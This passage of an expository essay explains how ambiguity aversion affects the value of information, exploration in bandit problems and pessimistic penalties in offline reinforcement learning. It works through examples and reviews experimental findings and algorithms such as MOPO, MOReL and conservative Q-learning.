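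The voter would have done better, by the standards they held beforehand, to ignore the message and choose the new policy, which is what a voter who keeps to the plan does. Cheng proves that if both sides follow the maxmin rule and the receiver keeps to the plan, the sender can gain no more by using ambiguity than by using an ordinary experiment. A sender who is less ambiguity-averse than the receiver can still benefit from ambiguity in some cases.

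### When better experiments remain more valuable

Refusing a free signal is an extreme case of preferring a less informative experiment to a more informative one. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell defined one experiment as more informative than another if adding noise to the first one's results reproduces the second one's. Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, give the example of an email service that loses 1 message in 100 and a telegraph that loses 1 in 10. Deleting a random eleventh of the emails that arrive leaves 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9 of all those sent, the same share as the telegraph delivers. Blackwell proved that one experiment is more informative than another if and only if it is at least as valuable to every expected-utility maximizer in every decision.

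Li and Zhou show that Blackwell's result extends to most of the common models of ambiguity aversion, including the maxmin, smooth and multiplier models, if the agent can commit to a plan and the ambiguity concerns only the state of the world. The probability of each result of the experiment in each state must be known. Under these conditions, the more informative experiment can't be worth less, because the agent could add noise to its results and follow any plan that the less informative one allows. This half of the proof doesn't use ambiguity aversion, but the converse does. An extreme optimist who thinks every distribution possible and always assumes the best one will value all experiments equally, so the optimist's valuations can't be used to tell which is more informative.

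Without commitment, the result does not hold in general. Lim identifies a condition under which it does, and motivates it with the example of a policymaker who must rely on a study of a different population. The effect of the policy in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect in the target population is within 1 of that, so it lies either between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The policymaker also believes the effect in the target population is zero on average, so approving the policy is worth zero before any data arrive.

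Suppose the data indicate the right study effect 80 percent of the time. After a bad result, the policymaker's worst case is that effects in the target population are large, at −3 or 3, and the expected effect is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 3 = −1.8. After a good result, the worst case is that they are small, at −1 or 1, and the expected effect is 0.6. The average of the two is −0.6, and with perfectly accurate data it would be −1. Better data make always approving the policy look worse, although they do not change what doing so will achieve. The data are still worth having in this example because the policymaker can reject the policy after a bad result and approve it after a good one, which is worth 0.3 on average.

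The problem arises because the two cases are linked. The policymaker believes the average effect is zero, so large harms in one case imply large benefits in the other, yet the policymaker assumes large effects after bad news and small ones after good news. Lim's condition, partially identified ambiguity, rules out such links. Under this condition, the possible states are divided into groups, and states in the same group can't be distinguished using the data. The agent must have a single probability for each group, and its uncertainty within one group must be unrelated to its uncertainty within another. The fair coin violates this condition because the same b determines the chance of heads when the coins match and when they differ.

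In a simpler case that passes, a ball comes from urn A or urn B with equal probability. Between 20 and 40 percent of A's balls are red, between 60 and 90 percent of B's are red, and the two compositions are unrelated. A bet that costs $4 and pays $10 on red is worth nothing to a maxmin agent, because the worst-case chance of winning is 40 percent. If the agent first learns which urn the ball came from, it can decline the bet for A and take it for B, where it is worth at least $2. The information is worth $1 because the ball comes from B half the time.

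Lim proves that under this condition a more informative experiment is always at least as valuable as a less informative one, even to an agent that chooses only after it sees the data, as long as the experiments don't distinguish between states in the same group. Lim concludes that statisticians should apply a worst-case rule after seeing their data only if the condition holds. The condition is demanding, since even an ordinary belief such as "the effect is zero on average" can violate it.

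### Does refusing information discredit the theory?

In a general attack on the ambiguity literature in 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that if the majority's choices in Ellsberg's experiment are rational, then so is other behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as turning down free information or letting sunk costs affect a decision. They thought it more likely that the majority misapply rules of thumb that serve them well elsewhere.

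Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that the refusal reflects an ordinary trade-off. Information has a positive value in itself even under ambiguity, but an agent that can't bind itself also values commitment, which it can sometimes get only by staying ignorant. In later work he modelled an agent that foresees its own changes of mind and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. As Li recounts, Siniscalchi also observed that a theorist who wants to allow every kind of ambiguity must accept that the agent's plans may conflict with its later choices, that it may care about events it knows didn't happen, or that it may care about the stages in which it learns the outcome.

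Siniscalchi answers the charge that ambiguity-averse agents dislike information as such. In the coin example, the agent would happily listen to the signal if it could bind itself to bet. But he assumes that the agent will decline the bet after the signal, and this assumption most needs defending. The agent knows beforehand that it will decline the bet whatever it hears, yet thinks that declining would be a mistake. Someone who finds this unacceptable can still keep ambiguity aversion by adopting Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules, with the drawback described above.

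Philosophers have had a similar debate about agents whose beliefs are sets of probabilities. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, examined cases in which a decision maker would pay to avoid free data, including some where the decision maker applies a worst-case rule to a set of distributions. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2016 that Good's theorem doesn't hold for such beliefs under any plausible decision rule. They preferred rules that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require it to.

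In the coin example, suppose a rule permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. After a match, betting is best if b is above 0.4 and declining is best if b is below 0.4, so the agent may do either. Under this rule, the agent has a reason to avoid the signal only if it expects to decline, whereas the maxmin rule forces it to decline. Bradley and Steele's position makes refusing information less of a problem for the theory, but also makes the theory less useful for predicting when an agent will refuse.

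### Do people refuse it?

Refusals outside the laboratory are hard to interpret. Li cites a 1996 study in which 40 percent of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer declined the results of a genetic test. Ambiguity aversion could explain this, but so could the reasons people in such studies gave, including worries about insurance, the test's accuracy and their own emotional reactions.

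In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) used urns to remove most of those reasons. Each of their two urns held 21 balls. Five were green and marked 1, five were blue and marked 2, and each of the other eleven was either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportion. For the first urn, participants chose between a bet on 1 or 2 and a bet on 3 or 4, with €10 for a win and €4 for a loss. Neither bet is ambiguous, because the chances of winning are 10/21 and 11/21 however the eleven balls divide. For the second urn, participants saw the colour of the drawn ball before choosing between the same two bets, and every payoff was 50 cents higher. They then decided which of their two chosen bets to keep.

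A Bayesian participant who thought 3s and 4s equally likely would keep the bet on the second urn and gain 50 cents. For a risk-neutral maxmin participant who considered every composition possible, the bet on 3 or 4 from the first urn is worth €4 + €6 × 11/21, or about €7.14. If this participant knows that the second ball is green, only 1 and 3 remain possible, and the number of 3s is unknown. The better bet is then on 1, which has a worst-case chance of 5/16 and a value of about €6.38. This participant would therefore give up the 50 cents and keep the first bet.

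In the experiment, 62 percent of participants did so. Two further choices measured their ambiguity aversion, and Kops and Pasichnichenko found that it correlated significantly with this behaviour. The published version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, adds that neither a dislike of complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the result. One weakness is that participants had already seen the colour when they made the final choice, so they were choosing between an informed position and an uninformed one rather than refusing information. Concluding that they would have paid to avoid the information requires assuming that they would have chosen the same way after seeing the other colour, which is reasonable given the symmetry of the urns.

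Shishkin and Ortoleva tested dilation more directly, with a design much like the two coins. Participants put a price on a $20 bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. In another question, they priced the same kind of bet after receiving a computer message about the ball's colour. The message named either the true colour or the opposite one, depending on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition. For a risk-neutral maxmin agent who thought the chance of a true message could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, the value of the bet would fall from $10 to $4 after either message. Participants also chose between having no message and having one along with a change of up to $5 in the prize, which showed what they would pay to receive or avoid it.

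The predicted fall didn't appear. Most participants who were averse or neutral to ambiguity didn't change their price. The more averse participants were no more likely to react, and ambiguity-averse participants typically valued the message at zero. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may use a different updating rule, such as Hanany and Klibanoff's, or may simply choose not to process a message that would make them worse off. The second explanation fits the behaviour of ambiguity-seeking participants well. They raised their prices substantially after the message, and the more they liked ambiguity, the more they raised them. But many of them still valued receiving the message at close to zero, which neither explanation accounts for.

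The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A message that may be a lie is easy to disregard, and a person who disregards it still has the original even odds. A participant who has seen that the ball is green knows for certain that it isn't a 2 or a 4, and would have to pretend otherwise to recover the hedge. Maxmin models with full Bayesian updating predict a loss in both cases, so they describe people's reactions to reliable partial information better than reactions to messages people have no reason to trust.

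## Do ambiguity-averse learners experiment less?

In the examples so far, the information came from outside the bet, as a tip, a count of the balls or a message. Often, though, an agent can find out how good an option is only by choosing it and accepting the result. A doctor learns how well a new treatment works by giving it to patients. This is awkward for an ambiguity-averse agent, because it can remove the ambiguity only by taking the bet it wants to avoid.

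### The bandit problem

The standard model of learning by trial and error is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. An agent faces several machines, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Each round it plays one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Exploration means choosing an arm partly for what the agent will learn from the result, even though another arm currently looks better.

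In the 1970s John Gittins and David Jones solved a large class of these problems exactly. As Chen and Urgun (2026) recount in *Schedules and Prioritization*, if later payoffs are discounted and an arm changes only when the agent plays it, the agent can consider each arm separately. It calculates a number for each, the Gittins index, and plays the arm with the highest one. The index is the largest value that the agent can obtain, by choosing when to give up on the arm, for the ratio

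expected discounted payoff before giving up ÷ expected discounted number of rounds before giving up

An arm that might be excellent can have a high index even if its average is poor, because the agent will drop it quickly if it turns out bad and stay with it if it turns out good.

Computer scientists often use a simpler principle, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is to score each arm by a high estimate of its value. The UCB1 rule, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, applies to payoffs between 0 and 1. After t rounds, an arm that the agent has tried n times gets the score

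average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Suppose that after 100 rounds one arm has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and another has averaged 0.5 over 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.46, so the agent plays the second. If that arm is good, the agent earns more, and if it's bad, its score soon falls.

An agent that subtracted the second term would play the first arm and have no reason to gather more data on the other. This pessimism has advantages when a machine must learn from a fixed dataset and can't experiment, but here it stops the agent from correcting its own mistakes.

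### A safe arm and an unknown arm

Suppose a safe arm pays 5 every round. An unknown arm pays either 10 every round or 0 every round, so a single try reveals which. The agent has T rounds and thinks the unknown arm is good with probability p. If it tries that arm first, it will stay with a good arm and leave a bad one, and it expects

p × 10T + (1 − p) × 5(T − 1)

Staying with the safe arm for the T remaining rounds yields 5T. Trying the uncertain arm is better if p, the chance that it is good, is above 1/(T + 1). This threshold is one half with one round left and one tenth with nine rounds left.

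Now suppose an agent that follows the maxmin rule knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.7. Trying is always worth less when p is lower, so the agent uses 0.2. A Bayesian agent uses 0.45, the middle of the range.

| Rounds | Safe arm throughout | Try first, Bayesian agent | Try first, maxmin agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.75 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 19 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 | 26.25 | 20 |
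| 5 | 25 | 33.5 | 26 |

The Bayesian agent tries the unknown arm if it has at least two rounds. The maxmin agent refuses to try it with two or three rounds, is indifferent with four, and tries it with five. So ambiguity aversion reduces exploration here, but the agent still explores when the horizon is long enough, because it loses out in only one round if the arm is bad and earns extra in every round if the arm is good.

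The exception is an agent that thinks p could be zero. It never tries, however many rounds remain, because every try is wasted in its worst case.

Greater risk raises the value of trying, whereas greater ambiguity lowers it for a maxmin agent. Suppose that there are two rounds and p is known to be one half. If the possible payoffs are 10 and 0, trying is worth 12.5. If they are 15 and −5, the average is the same but trying is worth 15, because the agent can abandon the arm if it turns out to be bad. If the payoffs stay at 10 and 0 but the range of p widens around one half, the maxmin agent values trying less.

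### Undervaluing tries and overpaying for answers

Anderson (2012) showed in theory that ambiguity-averse agents can explore too little without undervaluing information. They can have a Gittins index that is too low and yet pay more than an ambiguity-neutral agent to be told an arm's true average.

The two-arm example shows how both can be true. Over five rounds without discounting, the index is 10pT divided by 1 + p(T − 1), or about 8.0 for the Bayesian agent and 5.6 for the maxmin agent. The maxmin agent would therefore give up the unknown arm for a much smaller safe payment. But it would pay more than the Bayesian agent to learn the arm's quality before the first round. Both agents were going to try the arm anyway, so if the arm is bad, the answer saves them a wasted round, worth 5. The Bayesian agent puts the probability of a bad arm at 0.55 and pays up to 2.75, while the maxmin agent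 puts it at 0.8 and pays up to 4. The maxmin agent pays more because the answer protects it from the unknown odds that it would face by trying the arm.

The result depends on the horizon. Over two rounds, the maxmin agent wouldn't try the arm, so the answer is useful only if it is good news. The agent puts the chance of good news at 0.2 and pays 2 for the answer, less than the Bayesian agent's 2.75. A safe alternative had the same effect on the price of information earlier.

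Anderson tested the prediction with six two-armed bandits. According to an outline of the experiments in the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, each play of an arm either won or lost, and the chance of winning came from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for unknown chances. Anderson asked subjects for their index and the most they would pay to learn an arm's true average. Their indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and the amounts they would pay were significantly higher.

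Earlier experiments in Anderson's doctoral thesis, *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2001), had made some other explanations less likely. Subjects explored too little even when exploring had no separate cost and every arm was equally risky. Impatience for immediate payoffs didn't fit their choices either, because the amount needed to explain them changed over time.

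Two problems remain with ambiguity aversion as the explanation. First, if ambiguity means unknown odds, Anderson's arms may not have been ambiguous. An optimal index can be calculated only if the distribution of the arms' averages is specified, and an agent that knows this distribution faces a two-stage lottery with known odds. Second, Anderson counts a dislike of spread in the averages as ambiguity aversion, as the smooth model does, but someone could dislike two-stage lotteries only because they are complicated.

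The other problem is that poor planning can produce both errors. In the five-round example, a Bayesian who forgets that they can switch after a bad try compares 25 from the safe arm with 22.5 from the unknown one and stays with the safe arm. Being told the answer is then worth 11.25 to them, over four times what it is worth to a Bayesian who plans properly. The thesis contains some evidence for this kind of explanation. Subjects' errors changed with the number of rounds. They didn't change with small differences in the arms' means and variances, although ambiguity aversion predicts that they should. Anderson concluded that ambiguity aversion and mental shortcuts were both likely causes.

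### Do people explore when it pays?

*Shunning Uncertainty* by Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) gives more reason to suspect poor planning. In their experiments, people bet repeatedly on the colours of poker chips drawn from bags, and could choose between bags with known and unknown proportions of colours.

A simple example shows why the unknown bag should be attractive. Suppose a bag holds red and black chips in unknown proportion, and a person bets on two draws, returning the chip in between. They can toss a coin to choose the first colour, then make the second bet on whichever colour was drawn first. The first bet wins with probability 1/2. If a share p of the chips is red, the second wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2 and is 0.68 for a bag split 80 to 20. This plan therefore does at least as well as two bets on a bag known to be evenly split. Even a maxmin agent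 can accept the unknown bag if it accepts Raiffa's coin argument.

Even so, the people whom Trautmann and Zeckhauser studied often chose the known bag, which significantly lowered their expected winnings. When they did receive information, many chose against it, and showing them the best strategy beforehand helped only a little. Ambiguity aversion can explain why someone avoids the unknown bag, but not why someone who has just seen a red chip would bet on black. That bet could come from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result is less likely to occur again if it has just occurred.

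*Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment* measured people's ambiguity and risk preferences, then had them play a separate game in which they could explore or exploit what they already knew. Their ambiguity preferences predicted how they played, but their risk preferences didn't. This is more direct evidence for the role of ambiguity attitudes than the under-exploration itself, which has many possible causes.

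People explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues had participants play two slot machines. Each game began with a few forced plays, which in some games gave participants more information about one machine than the other. Participants then had either one free choice or six. On the first free choice, they were more likely to pick the less familiar machine if they had five more to come. The payoffs they had already seen could not explain this difference, so it must come from planning ahead. However, both agents in the two-arm example also explore more when more choices remain, so the result shows that people value exploration, but not whether ambiguity aversion reduces it.

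### Ambiguity that trying can't remove

In the two-arm example, one try resolves all the ambiguity. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) analyses a harder case in which part of the ambiguity never goes away. A safe arm yields r per unit of time. The other arm's average payoff is either low or high, and the agent has an ordinary probability for each. That arm's payoffs are also noisy, and the agent doesn't trust its model of the noise. It has Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, so it plans against an adversarial Nature that can distort the noise but is penalised for doing so.

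The agent's best strategy is to play the uncertain arm as long as its probability of a high average is above a threshold:

threshold = (λ − 1)η / (λ − η)

η = [r − low + σ²δ / (2α)] / (high − low)

λ = ½ × [1 + √(1 + 8δσ² / (high − low)²)]

Here σ is the size of the noise and δ is the agent's discount rate. The parameter α sets the penalty on Nature for distorting the noise, so a smaller α means a more ambiguity-averse agent. The term σ²δ/(2α) acts as a fixed deduction from the payoff of playing the uncertain arm. It doesn't shrink as the agent learns, because learning about the arm's average doesn't reduce the ambiguity about the noise.

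The number η is the threshold for an agent that ignores the value of learning. With the values from one of Pourbabaee's illustrations (r = 0.2, averages of 0 or 1, δ = 0.9, σ = 0.4 and α = 0.14), η is 0.71 and the actual threshold is 0.32. Without ambiguity aversion, they would be 0.20 and 0.05. The averse agent still plays the arm below η in order to learn, but it stops when the chance of a high average falls to 32 percent, while a neutral agent continues down to 5 percent. If α is below 0.09, the penalty for ambiguity is so large that the agent won't play the arm even when it is certain that the average is high.

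Pourbabaee then adds an expert who gives the agent continuous free information about the arm, with noise that the agent trusts. This always raises the agent's threshold, in this example from 0.32 to 0.64, because the agent can collect the safe payoff while it waits for good news. The neutral agent's threshold also rises, from 0.05 to 0.15, so ambiguity aversion isn't the cause. The example shows that an agent explores less itself when it has another way to learn.

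Once an agent with no expert to consult has gone back to a known arm, it tends to stay there. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Epstein and Zhang, 2022) cites a result that Michael Rothschild proved in 1974. With one known arm, one unknown arm and no final round, an agent that plays the known arm once will play it forever. It learns nothing from playing the known arm, so it faces the same choice in the next round. This is also true of Bayesian agents, but an ambiguity-averse agent can settle on the known arm sooner.

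### Settling for the familiar

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) studies what such behaviour leads to. A choice is self-confirming if it is best given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs agree with what the agent sees when it makes that choice. Its beliefs about options it never tries can be wrong, because nothing it sees contradicts them.

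A commuter's usual train takes 40 minutes, and a bus the commuter has never taken could average anywhere from 25 to 50 minutes. A Bayesian commuter who expects the bus to average 37.5 minutes takes it and soon learns its true average. A maxmin commuter assumes the bus averages 50 minutes and takes the train. After a thousand train trips, this commuter has learned nothing about the bus. If the bus actually averages 30 minutes, the commuter loses ten minutes on every trip, though no single choice looks like a mistake.

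Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of self-confirming outcomes grows as agents become more ambiguity-averse. The familiar option becomes less ambiguous with use, while the others stay as ambiguous as before. The researchers describe the result as a kind of status quo bias.

Taking the bus for a week as an experiment seems sensible, since the commuter risks losing 10 minutes a day for a week and could gain 15 minutes a day for years. Whether a maxmin commuter would do this depends on the set of distributions. If a 50-minute bus is the less likely possibility under every distribution, a long enough horizon justifies the experiment, as it did when p was at least 0.2. If the set includes a distribution under which the bus certainly takes 50 minutes, the experiment is a pure loss in the worst case, and the commuter never tries the bus. A maxmin commuter therefore stays permanently ignorant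 only if the horizon is short or the worst case is very extreme.

### Learning too long and stopping too soon

In all these examples, the agent can fall back on an option with a known payoff. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) removes that option. The agent must choose between two irreversible actions, each right in only one of two possible states of the world. It can pay for evidence before choosing, but either action could still be a mistake.

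Suppose a company must either launch a drug or drop it. The right decision is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. Testing costs 10 a month. If the drug works, proof arrives at an average rate of once a month. If it doesn't work, proof never arrives. Each month without proof divides the odds that the drug works by about 2.7. If no proof arrives, a Bayesian company stops testing when the probability that the drug works falls to 10 percent, because further testing is then worth only what it costs. Starting from 45 percent, the probability takes 2.0 months to fall that far.

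Now suppose the company follows the maxmin rule, starts with a range from 35 to 55 percent and updates every probability in the range separately. At the start, its best plan is to stop after 2.1 months, which gives an expected payoff of 79 whether or not the drug works. But after 2.1 months the company is about to drop the drug, so its worst case is that the drug works. The top of its range is still 13 percent, and it continues until the top falls to 10 percent, after 2.4 months. Auster and colleagues compare the company to a theorist who can't stop trying to prove a theorem because it might still be true.

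With greater ambiguity, a company that can foresee its own behaviour may also stop too early. Suppose the range runs from 10 to 85 percent. If the company kept testing until the top of the range reached 10 percent, it would test for 3.9 months. At the start, it mainly fears that the drug doesn't work and that all this testing would be wasted. But dropping the drug immediately would be even worse if the drug works, so the company randomizes. Auster and colleagues' formulas imply that it drops the drug at a rate of 0.28 per month at first, falling to 0.21 per month after 1.8 months. If no proof arrives in that time, there is about a 37 percent chance that it will have dropped the drug. If it hasn't, it continues for the full 3.9 months. While the company is randomizing, its expected payoff from then on is the same whether or not the drug works, so the ambiguity no longer matters.

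To stop early, a company must foresee that it won't keep to its plans. A company that always followed its latest plan without noticing this would only ever test for too long. Randomizing is less essential. Auster and colleagues show that when ambiguity is large enough, an agent that can't randomize also stops early, at one particular point. Both stopping early and testing for too long depend on the agent's plans conflicting with its later choices. If its set of distributions is rectangular, there is no such conflict, and the agent stops at one of two fixed boundaries, as a Bayesian would.

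There is little direct evidence that people behave like this. Auster and colleagues cite a survey in which indecisive people also tended to be impulsive. That fits their theory, but many other things could make a person both indecisive and impulsive.

The drug example differs from the bandit examples because of what happens when the agent stops gathering information. In the two-arm example, the worst case is bad news about the unknown arm whatever the agent does, so the maxmin agent acts like a pessimistic Bayesian. In the drug example, the worst case depends on what the company is about to do. Even if the company thought the chance that the drug worked could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, it would still pay for tests, and would drop the drug at a constant rate of 0.32 a month. In contrast, the maxmin agent that thought p could be zero never tried the unknown arm, because it could fall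 back on 5 a round.

### Worst-case learners that still explore

The standard solution to bandit problems is to choose the arm with the highest index. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, prove that this rule remains optimal under ambiguity for an agent that evaluates uncertain payoffs cautiously, given independent arms and a slightly relaxed definition of optimality.

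Chen and Urgun identify preferences that lead to such a rule. They treat each arm as a project that progresses only when the agent works on it, and its index as the highest price per period at which the agent would still work on it. Their main condition is that two equally good ways of starting a project stay equally good when the same later stage follows both. This lets the agent subtract a price for its time without changing how it ranks what comes afterwards. Versions of the maxmin, multiplier and Choquet models can satisfy this condition, so ambiguity aversion changes the value of each index without invalidating the method.

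Chen and Urgun also explain why it matters whether ambiguity is separate for each project or shared across them. If the agent considers the worst case over all its projects together, the worst assumption about one project can depend on the agent's plans for another. Unrelated projects then become linked, and no project has its own index. Chen and Urgun avoid this by giving each project separate ambiguity, which is reasonable for a household repair and a work deadline but less so for two investments exposed to the same recession.

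Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) approaches the problem from machine learning. Each arm has a set of possible payoff distributions, and each time the agent plays an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. The agent doesn't know which set belongs to which arm. Kosoy measures its performance by regret, the difference between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the sets. For problems similar to the commonly studied linear bandits, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper limit on its regret.

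Suppose arm A's average payoff on each round is between 4 and 6, and arm B's is either between 2 and 12 or between 7 and 9. An agent that knew B's true range would value A at 4 and B at either 2 or 7, depending on the range. An agent that assumed the worst about everything it didn't know would value B at 2 and never play it. If B's true range was 7 to 9, the agent's regret would grow every round. To keep regret low whichever range is true, the agent has to play B often enough to find out whether it pays well. In this framework, the agent can explore and still be cautious, because it assumes the worst only about what it can't learn, which is what the adversary will do within each range.

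## What does pessimism do to a machine that learns from fixed data?

Kosoy's agent can play an arm again to find out more about it, but many machines can't experiment like this. In reinforcement learning, a machine uses the rewards for past actions to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It usually learns by trial and error, which is expensive or dangerous when the machine is treating patients or driving a car. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses fixed data on past decisions and their results, such as hospital records or logs of human driving.

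An agent that can't test its guesses tends to overrate actions it has rarely seen. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain why with a bandit problem. Suppose one action pays 0.5 on average, ten others pay 0 on average, and individual payoffs vary with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains 100 trials of the good action and one trial of each of the others. There is about a 97 percent chance that at least one of the ten single trials beat the good action's average. An agent that picks the action with the highest average in the data will therefore almost always pick one whose true average is 0.

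An agent that can experiment corrects this mistake by trying the action and seeing what reward it brings. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent can't do this. The error also spreads in tasks with many steps. The agent values each action partly by what it could do next, so one overrated action makes the actions leading to it look better too.

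### Subtracting a penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. Suppose a familiar action has averaged 0.6 over 400 trials and a rare one has averaged 0.8 over 4, and the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. The familiar action scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the rare one scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30, so the agent picks the familiar one. Adding 1/√n instead gives 0.65 and 1.30, so the agent picks the rare one. Optimistic bandit algorithms add a bonus of this kind to encourage exploration, and Jin and colleagues describe their penalty as an exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

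The penalty limits how much the agent can lose. Suppose every action's observed average is within its penalty of the true average. Then

true value of the chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2 × penalty of the best action

The agent loses at most 0.1 if the familiar action is really best, however many rare actions the dataset contains, but it could lose as much as 1 if a rare action is best.

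Jin and colleagues extend this argument to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step, estimates the value of each action, subtracts a penalty and picks the action with the highest result. It then uses the penalized values to do the same for each earlier step in turn. The agent's total loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties it would incur by following the best policy, so the data need to cover only what the best policy does. Jin and colleagues also prove that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee for problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.

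### MOPO, MOReL and conservative Q-learning

Three algorithms from 2020 apply the same idea to neural networks. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first train a model to predict what each action does, then train the agent inside that model as if it were a simulator. Without a penalty, the agent may exploit errors in the simulator. MOPO therefore replaces the reward r for taking action a in state s with

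r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the simulator is never higher than its real return. Yu and colleagues can't guarantee this in practice. They train several networks, each of which predicts a spread of possible next states, and use the largest predicted spread as u.

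*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets a sharper boundary than MOPO. It also trains several models and compares their predictions for each state and action. If the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, MOReL treats the action as unknown. In the simulator, an unknown action sends the agent permanently to a state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward at every step. A MOPO agent can take the penalty for a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states.

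MOReL's loss depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, so two policies can differ by at most 200 in total. With unlimited data from the same source, MOReL is guaranteed to lose at most about 73 if the best policy enters unknown territory after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it does so after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also construct cases in which every offline method loses nearly this much, because the data don't contain the information needed to do better.

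Conservative Q-learning doesn't need a simulator. It trains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, by minimizing

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions) + ½ × (squared prediction error)

The first term pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain. In a problem with only one step, minimizing this loss lowers an action's value by

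α × (policy's share ÷ data's share − 1)

The rare action makes up about 1 percent of the data in the earlier example. If the policy always chose that action and α were 0.005, the action's value would fall from 0.8 to 0.3. The penalty shrinks as the policy chooses the action less, so the two actions become equally attractive when the policy chooses the rare one about 40 percent of the time. If α were 0.1, they would be equally attractive at 3 percent. Conservative Q-learning therefore draws the policy towards the proportions in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the method doesn't overestimate the policy's average value, though it may still overestimate the value of individual actions.

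### How close this is to the maxmin rule

In the bandit example, the penalized score is the lowest true average consistent with the data, so choosing the highest score is the maxmin rule. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes this connection and cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms as one justification for pessimism.

For tasks with many steps, the equivalent is a robust decision process. An ordinary decision process specifies the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, while a robust one specifies a set of such probabilities, and the agent plans for the worst of them. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses a pessimistic algorithm that builds this set from the data. Planning is simplest if the worst case for one action doesn't restrict the worst case for another.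 This condition is a form of the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider used to make maxmin agents follow their plans. It has a similar drawback here, since the agent may prepare for a combination of worst cases that can't happen together.

MOReL is a crude version of this rule. It trusts its model completely in known territory and assumes the worst everywhere else.

MOPO only partly resembles ambiguity aversion, because its original penalty also covers risk. If an action works like a fair coin toss, every network will predict a wide spread of results, even after a million observations. MOPO would penalize the action even though its odds are known. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls MOPO's estimator "max aleatory", after the technical term for irreducible randomness, and notes that later researchers tried alternatives.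 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty in such methods typically measures disagreement between models, which is closer to ambiguity.

Conservative Q-learning also differs in that its penalty depends on an action's share of the data. It would treat 400 trials out of 40,400 just like 4 out of 404, although the odds are far better known in the larger dataset. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller penalty weight, α, is enough to prevent overestimation as the data grow, but the designer has to lower it.

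The reasons for caution also differ. Ellsberg's subjects preferred the known urn even though they had seen no draws from either, so a lucky sample couldn't have misled them. An engineer who cares only about average reward and has no aversion to ambiguity may still add a penalty, because picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance.

Pessimism is partly a substitute for a good prior, since a Bayesian agent can make a similar correction without it. If the agent starts out expecting an average reward of 0.5 from each action, and gives that expectation as much weight as 16 trials, it will estimate about 0.60 for the familiar action and 0.56 for the rare one, so it picks the familiar one. If the prior had the weight of only 4 trials, the agent would estimate 0.65 for the rare action and pick that instead.

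### What the penalty achieved

Most early comparisons used D4RL, a 2020 benchmark with simulated running and hopping robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Across twelve datasets, Kidambi and colleagues reported averages of 64 for MOReL, 55 for conservative Q-learning, 37 for MOPO and 4 for a standard algorithm not adjusted for offline data. These figures favour MOReL, which is the group's own method and the only one they ran. They copied the other results from earlier papers.

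MOPO's penalty explains only part of the gap between 4 and 37, since MOPO also uses a simulator. In Yu and colleagues' results, MOPO averaged 37, while an almost identical method without the penalty averaged about 24, slightly below the 25 for imitating the actions in the data. The penalty therefore helped on average, but on one hopping dataset that included expert behaviour, MOPO scored only 24, compared with 56 for the version without the penalty and 112 for imitation.

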